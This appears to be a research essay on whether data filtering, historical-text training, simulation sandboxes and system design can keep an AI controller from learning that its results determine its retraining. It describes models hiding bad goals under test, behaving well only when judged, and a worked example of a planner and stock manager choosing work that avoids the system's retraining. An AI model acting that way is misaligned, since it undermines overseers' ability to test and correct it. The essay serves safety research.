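Deleting all self-knowledge would also be a mistake. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests for language models, argues that a model needs "a minimal self-model of its competence and uncertainty" to judge whether it can answer a question. A chemistry system without such a self-model would make worse decisions about when to repeat an experiment. Developers would have to remove situational awareness while keeping the system's estimates of its own errors, but Roland and colleagues warn that no method may be able to separate capabilities that overlap heavily.

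The relearning results are less reassuring for self-knowledge than for biology. Biology takes a lot of text to restore because it is a huge subject, but one sentence can state the fact that matters most for deception, which is that current results affect what the system will become. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be vulnerable when someone supplies the missing information in a prompt, and a maintenance notice could do that by accident.

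### Systems whose parts add up to a self-model

A complete system might have a self-model even if none of its components does. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboHarn-Evo*, kept a robot's language model and motion software fixed, and let the system record the results of its actions. After 80 practice attempts, its success rate on new arrangements of the same kinds of task was 75.0% with GPT-5.5, up from 48.3%. With GPT-6 it was 88.3%, up from 70.0%. All the new knowledge was in the external notes, so an inspection of the network's parameters would have missed it.

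The robot software in *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (Zhang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) goes further by storing an estimate of how often each of its skills succeeds. When it chooses what to practise, it multiplies a task's novelty score by 4r(1 − r), where r is the average success rate of the skills the task needs. That factor is 1 when r is 50% and 0.36 when r is 90%, so the system favours tasks that use skills it has only partly mastered. The success rates are a policy self-model, but they are stored in a shared library rather than in the language models that write the plans and code.

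Parts that are harmless separately could also, when combined, contain the fact the safety case must exclude. Suppose the arm's planner has no information about retraining, and a separate stock manager estimates what leftover chemicals will be worth next month. The manager has learned from old records that the laboratory's methods have a 60% chance of changing and making the stock worthless after a week with yields below 80%, but only a 10% chance after a better week.

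The planner can choose a week of exploratory experiments, which are worth 10 and would yield 70%, or a week of routine ones, which are worth 7 and would yield 85%. The stock is worth 20 if the methods stay the same. The planner sends both options to the manager, which values the stock at 0.4 × 20 = 8 after the exploratory week and 0.9 × 20 = 18 after the routine one. The totals are 18 and 25, so the planner chooses the routine work. If the methods change because engineers retrain the planner, the system has acted to avoid its own retraining, even though the planner had only the manager's valuations of the stock and the manager had only a pattern in records about stock.

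blallo recognised a version of this problem. Two selfless agents with instructions to protect each other would each guard the other without understanding that the other was guarding it. Neither would refer to itself, but together they would preserve themselves.

### What a designer would have to verify

A designer would have to start by examining the information that reaches each component, including timings, failure rates and records of past choices. One test would be to train a separate program on the learner's inputs and see whether it can predict when engineers will retrain the system. If it can, a capable learner might also be able to. The designer would also have to examine internal activity, because a model can contain information it can't report, as Izawa and colleagues' models did. After deleting any knowledge, the designer would need to try restoring it, both with further training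 and with a short notice in the prompt.

Standard tests of situational awareness would not settle whether an architecture can keep self-knowledge out. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) judges the evidence on situational awareness conflicted, partly because the studies mix several things together. For instance, a model might recognise a test because it memorised a public benchmark rather than because it understands its own situation.

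The complete system would need to be tested separately, with its memory switched on and over several rounds of retraining. Engineers could change the retraining rule and leave the chemistry alone. In the stock example, lowering the threshold from 80% to 60% would cut the risk after the exploratory week to 10%. Once the manager had learned the new pattern, the exploratory option would be worth 10 + 18 = 28, and the planner would switch to it. If the plan changed only because the retraining rule had changed, the system must have been using information about its own retraining, whichever component held it. If the plan stayed the same, the system might lack information about the rule, but it might also not have learned the new rule yet, or the change might have been too small to affect its choice.

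## Whether training data can keep self-knowledge out

Any architecture that uses a language model also gets the knowledge the model learned from its training data, so developers could also try to control that data. Data filtering means removing chosen subjects from the text before training. For the laboratory arm's controller, developers might train a model on chemistry and most other human knowledge but leave out every document about neural networks, AI companies and safety tests.

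Such a filter removes statements about AI, such as an article explaining that companies retrain models that misbehave. But the controller might still infer its situation from indirect traces in the remaining text, including ones the filter creates, like a conspicuous gap where a subject ought to be. Filtering also does nothing about evidence the controller might encounter during use, such as a prompt that calls it an AI assistant, a search result or an error message.

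### Removing a subject from the training text

The best evidence that filtering works comes from *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep language models ignorant of facts related to biological weapons. They compiled a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject and flagged any training document that contained at least two of the terms. Their stronger filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training text. For the last stage of training, a weaker version used a small classifier to keep flagged documents that were harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train a model.

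The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on equal amounts of filtered or unfiltered text. On one test of the removed knowledge, which scored each possible answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general knowledge didn't measurably suffer. The researchers tried to restore the removed knowledge by training the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the relevant science over 10,000 steps, but the models resisted relearning throughout. Earlier safeguards, which developers apply to a finished model, usually fail within a few hundred steps.

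The filter gave no protection when the knowledge was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When each question came with its abstract, the filtered models answered well. A second safeguard called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes the forbidden subject, stopped models from using the abstracts. But no model, even with both safeguards, held up when it was both retrained and given an abstract.

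Removing whole documents also discards useful text. A filter might drop an entire paper on catalysts because one paragraph describes training a neural network to predict yields. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) filters individual tokens instead. One version lets the model read the unwanted tokens but doesn't train it to predict them. Another replaces them with a marker for hidden text.

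Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on data filtered to remove medical content. An ordinary model could match their largest filtered models on medical text with less than one seven-thousandth of the training compute. These filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. When whole documents were filtered out instead, an ordinary model needed about one-thirtieth of the compute to match the result.

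The slowdown grew with model size, which is encouraging because larger models might have made better use of whatever the filter missed. But the slowdown is measured relative to unfiltered models, which also improve as they grow. Larger filtered models still predicted medical text better than smaller ones, though they improved more slowly than unfiltered models. If a dangerous piece of self-knowledge requires only a little understanding, a model could be slowed thousands of times over by this measure and still acquire it.

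### Why self-knowledge may be harder to remove

Medicine and virology consist of many particular facts, most of which a model cannot work out for itself. Self-knowledge is different because a single sentence can supply the fact that matters most for deception, as the experiments on knowledge localization also suggested.

If a dataset contains 500 million documents and 9% of them mention AI, a filter that catches 99.9% of those would still leave 45,000. Many of these would probably mention that developers test their AI systems and change them according to the results, whereas a model trained on the same number of virology documents might learn a few scattered facts about viruses.

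Models can also learn from fragments. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 could produce basic French after training on English documents, some of which happened to quote a sentence or two of French. A filter meant to remove text about AI would similarly have to catch passing references in novels, news reports and product manuals.

A stricter filter might add its own traces. A model that reads thousands of chemistry papers with a marker in place of certain passages has evidence that somebody edited them. If it can read dates, it might also detect a gap where thousands of scientists refer to a method that nobody explains. Even without such gaps, the tasks people set a model contain information about those people, as Kumar and Garrabrant argued about puzzles.

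None of this shows that a model would draw the right conclusion. A gap in the literature has many possible explanations, and a model that had never encountered the idea of machine learning would have to invent it before it could recognise that machine learning had produced it. A sceptic could answer that people invented the idea, so a capable enough model could too. But the model might not need to invent it, since understanding the fact that matters most for deception doesn't require any concept of a neural network.

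The evidence also differs in how often it appears. A virology model gets a paper on viruses only when someone gives it one, while the arm's controller handles its own commands, errors and logs every time it runs. The experiment in which O'Brien and colleagues supplied the missing facts in the prompt is therefore closer to the controller's normal working conditions than the one in which they withheld those facts.

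### How models come to describe themselves as AI

Developers who filter the main training text might still put back the information they removed when they turn the model into an assistant. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) traced the stages at which two families of small, openly published models came to describe themselves as AI. The phrase "as an AI language model" never appears in the Pile, a collection of 383 billion tokens that predates the spread of chatbots. It appears about 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma, a later collection, and about 2,664 times per billion in the sample dialogues that developers used to train OLMo 2 as an assistant.

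Dolma contains roughly 730 instances of the phrase in 2.6 trillion tokens, while the dialogues contain about 1,700 in only 0.65 billion tokens.

OLMo 2 rarely referred to itself as an AI before it was trained on dialogues, though Šekrst had expected it to pick up the habit from web text. It often wrote about chatbots as characters, but at the end of that first stage of training it referred to itself as an AI in only 1.8% of the texts Šekrst sampled. The figure rose to 31.1% after the training on dialogues and was 33.8% in the finished assistant. When Šekrst removed the formatting that marks an assistant's turn to speak, the finished assistant's figure fell to 5.2%.

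So a designer has to control the dialogues as carefully as the main text, and perhaps the format as well. But a model that calls itself an AI doesn't necessarily know that it is one. When Šekrst asked the finished assistant to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human life in 24 of 25 attempts, with details such as walks by the river. It may have learned only which sentences suit which occasion. These models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, and larger ones may connect the sentences to their own situation more reliably.

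### What changes when the text about AI changes

One experiment did filter text about AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, wanted to find out whether models learn to misbehave by reading about AI systems that misbehave. They trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters:

- The unfiltered version read ordinary web text.
- The filtered version read the same text without most discussion of AI or stories about malevolent machines. The filter flagged about 9% of the main training text, and the researchers replaced it with other documents.
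- A third version read ordinary text plus invented documents in which AI systems behave badly, making up about 1% of the total.
- A fourth read ordinary text plus a similar quantity of invented documents in which AI systems behave well.

The researchers then gave each version thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. The table shows how often each version chose the misaligned action before any training as an assistant. The researchers had based the invented documents on the scenarios in the first column of results, but not on those in the second.

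| Training text | Scenarios matched to the invented documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of bad AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

These figures measure how the models behave, not whether they know what they are. The prompts told each model that it was an AI, so even a model with no self-knowledge would have had that information before it answered. The filter also deliberately left basic knowledge about AI in place. The filtered model might have had as much situational awareness as the unfiltered one and chosen better because it had read fewer stories about treacherous machines.

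The experiment is still useful to designers of domain-restricted AI because it shows what might happen if their precautions failed. The filtered model is much like a domain-restricted model that was trained on little text about AI and then learns from a prompt that it is an AI. In these tests, the filtered model made fewer bad choices than a model trained on ordinary data, but more than three times as many as a model trained on text about well-behaved AI systems. A developer who expects a model to find out that it is an AI might therefore do better to add good examples than to remove text about AI.

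That conclusion is tentative because the scenarios were simple and the models small. The benefit of the good examples lasted through later training as an assistant. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time on the matched scenarios, compared with 34% for the unfiltered version.

### Training inside a censored simulation

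Developers could train a model in an invented world that never contained AI, instead of removing AI from a description of the real world. The model would learn inside a simulation sandbox, an environment censored to exclude information about its training and the world outside. It would lack modern knowledge and therefore most of its commercial value. Before training a useful model with a powerful architecture, developers would use the sandbox to test whether that architecture develops goals they didn't intend. The proposal's advocate estimates that testing every major new design this way would roughly double the cost of training.

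The test has a real advantage, because a model that doesn't know about testing has no reason to hide a bad goal.

Even a simulated world with every reference to AI and computers removed could reveal to a model that its results have consequences for it. For example, the simulation might restart after every failure, or the model's habits might change after each run of poor results. A model with a record of these events could represent them as fate or a god's judgement. It might then behave well whenever it expected to be judged, even with no concept of a computer. Developers would therefore have to hide the pattern of correction as well as the vocabulary of AI.

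It is also unclear how far the sandbox results would apply to a useful model, which would train on modern text and so learn about AI companies, laboratories and perhaps the sandbox itself. The difference in training data might give it different goals. Sandbox tests could show that an architecture is dangerous, but a good result would be weaker evidence about the useful model.

### Models that have read nothing modern

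Researchers have already built something similar for other purposes. Historians and social scientists want language models that don't know how events turned out, so several teams have trained models only on old text. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes Polish models trained on text from before 1918, explains that a model trained only on old documents, unlike a modern model imitating the past, has no later knowledge to suppress.

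When it was released, talkie was the largest of these projects. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. The text includes books, newspapers, patents and scientific journals, but nothing about digital computers. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a smaller model trained on text from 1700 to 1913.

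Both teams found that an early cutoff date is hard to enforce. An earlier version of talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list some of the laws he signed. The full-sized model has some information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Levine and colleagues point to misdated modern documents and to modern introductions and footnotes in old books.

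Luo and colleagues traced two leaks into their own training data. TypewriterLM had information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. Both facts came from publication series that began before 1913. Library records dated each series by its first volume, so later volumes passed the filter. In a test, TypewriterLM correctly explained and dated no more than 0.1% of the later events, but it managed only 6.2% of the earlier ones, so the 0.1% partly reflects how little it could recall overall.

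Some leaks reveal facts about the training data itself. Luo and colleagues report that an earlier model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 sometimes produced the words "Digitized by Google", so they removed web addresses, catalogue numbers and library ownership stamps from their own data. Such a phrase is indirect evidence of the model's situation because it shows that someone later copied and collected the documents. A model would need far more understanding than these have to infer why someone did so.

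Training the models to hold a conversation creates another leak. Levine and colleagues took their first examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then used one modern AI model to score talkie's answers and another to generate conversations with it. After this training, the smaller version answered in numbered lists, in the style of a modern website. Luo and colleagues were stricter. They limited each of their model's training responses to words from an old source passage and a short list of common function words. This prevents a modern AI from teaching the model to call itself an assistant.

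### What these models take themselves to be

Talkie offers a hint of how a model might describe itself if it had never read about AI. When a user asked it to describe itself in human terms, it said it was an unmarried writer of Scottish and English descent, born in Virginia in 1856 and educated at Princeton, and gave no indication that it was a machine.

This is weak evidence, because the question asked for a human description. OLMo 2's assistant also described a human life in its diary, even though its training dialogues repeatedly identified it as an AI. A first-person story may reflect the kind of text a model was trained on rather than any belief about itself.

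According to Landymore, in *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data*, talkie developer David Duvenaud explained that the model has no standing instructions telling it about itself and that, as far as the team could tell, it wasn't yet capable enough to work out its own cutoff date. Talkie's ignorance could result from its training data or from its limited ability. A more capable model trained on the same data might notice that it knows of no events after 1930.

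Researchers also need to distinguish a model that lacks knowledge of AI from one that is playing a character who lacks it. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) includes a guide for judging whether a modern model has adopted the character of a person living in the 19th century. One condition is that the model gives a year in the 1800s as the current year. A modern model could pass after further training and still have all its information about AI, so a test of situational awareness would have to examine what the model knows apart from the character.

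### What the restrictions cost

Removing one subject from the training data appears to reduce general performance very little. Across seven standard tests, Tice and colleagues' filtered model averaged 0.48 after training as an assistant, compared with 0.49 for the unfiltered one. A stricter filter that also removed basic knowledge of AI might reduce performance more, particularly in fields such as chemistry, where researchers now routinely use machine learning. Removing only the tokens about AI could limit this loss by keeping the rest of each paper.

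Removing the modern world from training data makes a model less capable. On a set of easy multiple-choice school science questions, TypewriterLM answered 43.3% correctly, while Qwen3-4B, a modern model with just over half as many parameters, answered 77.4% correctly. The tests' modern language accounts for part of such gaps. When Luo and colleagues rewrote questions about everyday situations in an older style, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0% and Qwen3-4B's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%, but the modern model still led by 14 points.

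Levine and colleagues made a closer comparison by training a modern twin of talkie with the same design and amount of computing. Talkie did about as well as its twin on basic language and arithmetic but worse on knowledge. Leaving out questions that nobody could have answered in 1930 roughly halved the overall difference. The researchers suspect poor scans explain some of the rest. In their experiments, a model trained on raw machine transcriptions of old books learned 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions.

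Talkie could also write very simple programs after seeing examples, although its training data predates the first digital computer. All of its correct solutions were one-line programs or small changes to an example. In *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, Talkie wrote period passages better than GPT-4o, but recent reasoning models were far ahead on most tasks.

The supply of old text also limits how large these models can grow. A common rule is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, which is talkie's ratio, with 260 billion tokens for 13 billion parameters. Levine and colleagues think they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough by that rule for a model of about 50 billion parameters. They expect such a model to be about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Its training text would still contain nothing about nylon, which was first produced in 1935,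 so it would lack basic knowledge that a chemist needs. Historical text is therefore much more promising for studying self-knowledge than for building a useful domain-restricted AI.

### Leaks through prompts, tools and search

Once people use a filtered model, each task gives it new information. The arm's controller might read a supplier's website that asks visitors to prove they aren't robots, or software documentation written for "AI agents". If each task had a one in a thousand chance of revealing the controller's situation, the chance of at least one leak in 1,000 tasks would be 63%.

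If every task starts with a fresh copy of the model, a leak affects only that task, but the information can persist if the system stores notes or trains on its own records. Engineers could restrict the controller to a fixed library of chemical data, but then it couldn't look up last month's results.

A model may also need very little explicit information to tell that it is being tested. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers showed models transcripts of conversations and asked whether each was an evaluation. The models distinguished evaluations from ordinary use with high sensitivity. But the researchers raised the possibility of a test by asking, and the models had been trained on a lot of text about AI. A model trained with that text filtered out would have the same clues but might not know what they meant.

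Critics argue that filtering is redundant because a model can still get the filtered information from prompts and tools. If developers can stop it from misusing what it finds in a search, they should also be able to stop it from misusing what it has memorised. This is a fair objection to filtering as a complete solution. But prompts and tool outputs leave a record that engineers can search for references to AI or retraining, whereas information stored in a model's weights is much harder to find. Filtering could at least make that record a better guide to what the model has had a chance to learn.

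### An experiment with equally capable models

Researchers could train two equally capable models, filtering text about AI out of the training data for only one, and test what each can infer about itself before and after a period of use. The figures on models that suspect they are being tested lack this comparison.

Two existing pairs of models come close. The talkie-lm project page, *talkie 13b*, offers a modern twin of talkie for controlled comparisons. But the twin knows more about nearly everything since 1930, so if it showed more situational awareness, the cause could be its training on text about AI or its greater knowledge of the world. Tice and colleagues' filtered and unfiltered models are much closer in ability, but the filtered one retains basic knowledge about AI, and both learned to be assistants from the same modern conversations.

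To build a better pair of models, researchers could start with Tice and colleagues' method and a stricter filter. Each of Tice and colleagues' training runs took about 20,000 hours on a single high-end AI chip, which a large laboratory could afford. The researchers would replace the removed text with other material until the two models did equally well in chemistry and general reasoning. They would then teach both models to follow instructions using examples that never mention AI, perhaps with Luo and colleagues' restriction on vocabulary.

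The tests must not supply the knowledge they are meant to detect. Many direct questions, including some like those in the Situational Awareness Dataset, would reveal to the model that AI systems exist and that it might be one. Researchers could instead check whether the model's choices depend on its situation. For example, they could give it chemistry tasks that reward fast, careless work more, and include in some of them a routine notice that this week's results will determine next month's methods. If the model became more careful only when it saw the notice, it would be using the link between its results and its future. Researchers could also examine its internal activity.

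Both models would then spend several weeks running the same simulated laboratory, with the same logs, tools and occasional retraining. Researchers would add clues gradually, from an unexplained change in habits to a message that names the system as an AI, and repeat the tests after each. At the end, they would clear both models' notes and test the models again to see whether any self-knowledge had entered the weights.

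Suppose the notice changed the unfiltered model's choices in 30% of tasks at the start. If it also changed the filtered model's choices in about 30% of tasks, that would strongly support the critics of domain-restricted AI, because competence would be producing the awareness without help from text about AI. If the filtered model's figure began at 2% and jumped to 30% after one maintenance message, filtering would have delayed the knowledge without making it hard to acquire. If the figure stayed near 2% through weeks of clues, filtering would be a far better safeguard than the results on prompts suggest.

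The researchers would need to repeat the comparison with models of several sizes. A small filtered model might fail to recognise its situation because it isn't capable enough, the same reason talkie apparently can't work out its cutoff date. If awareness rose steadily with size while the training data stayed the same, even a filter that worked perfectly on today's models would offer little assurance about later ones.
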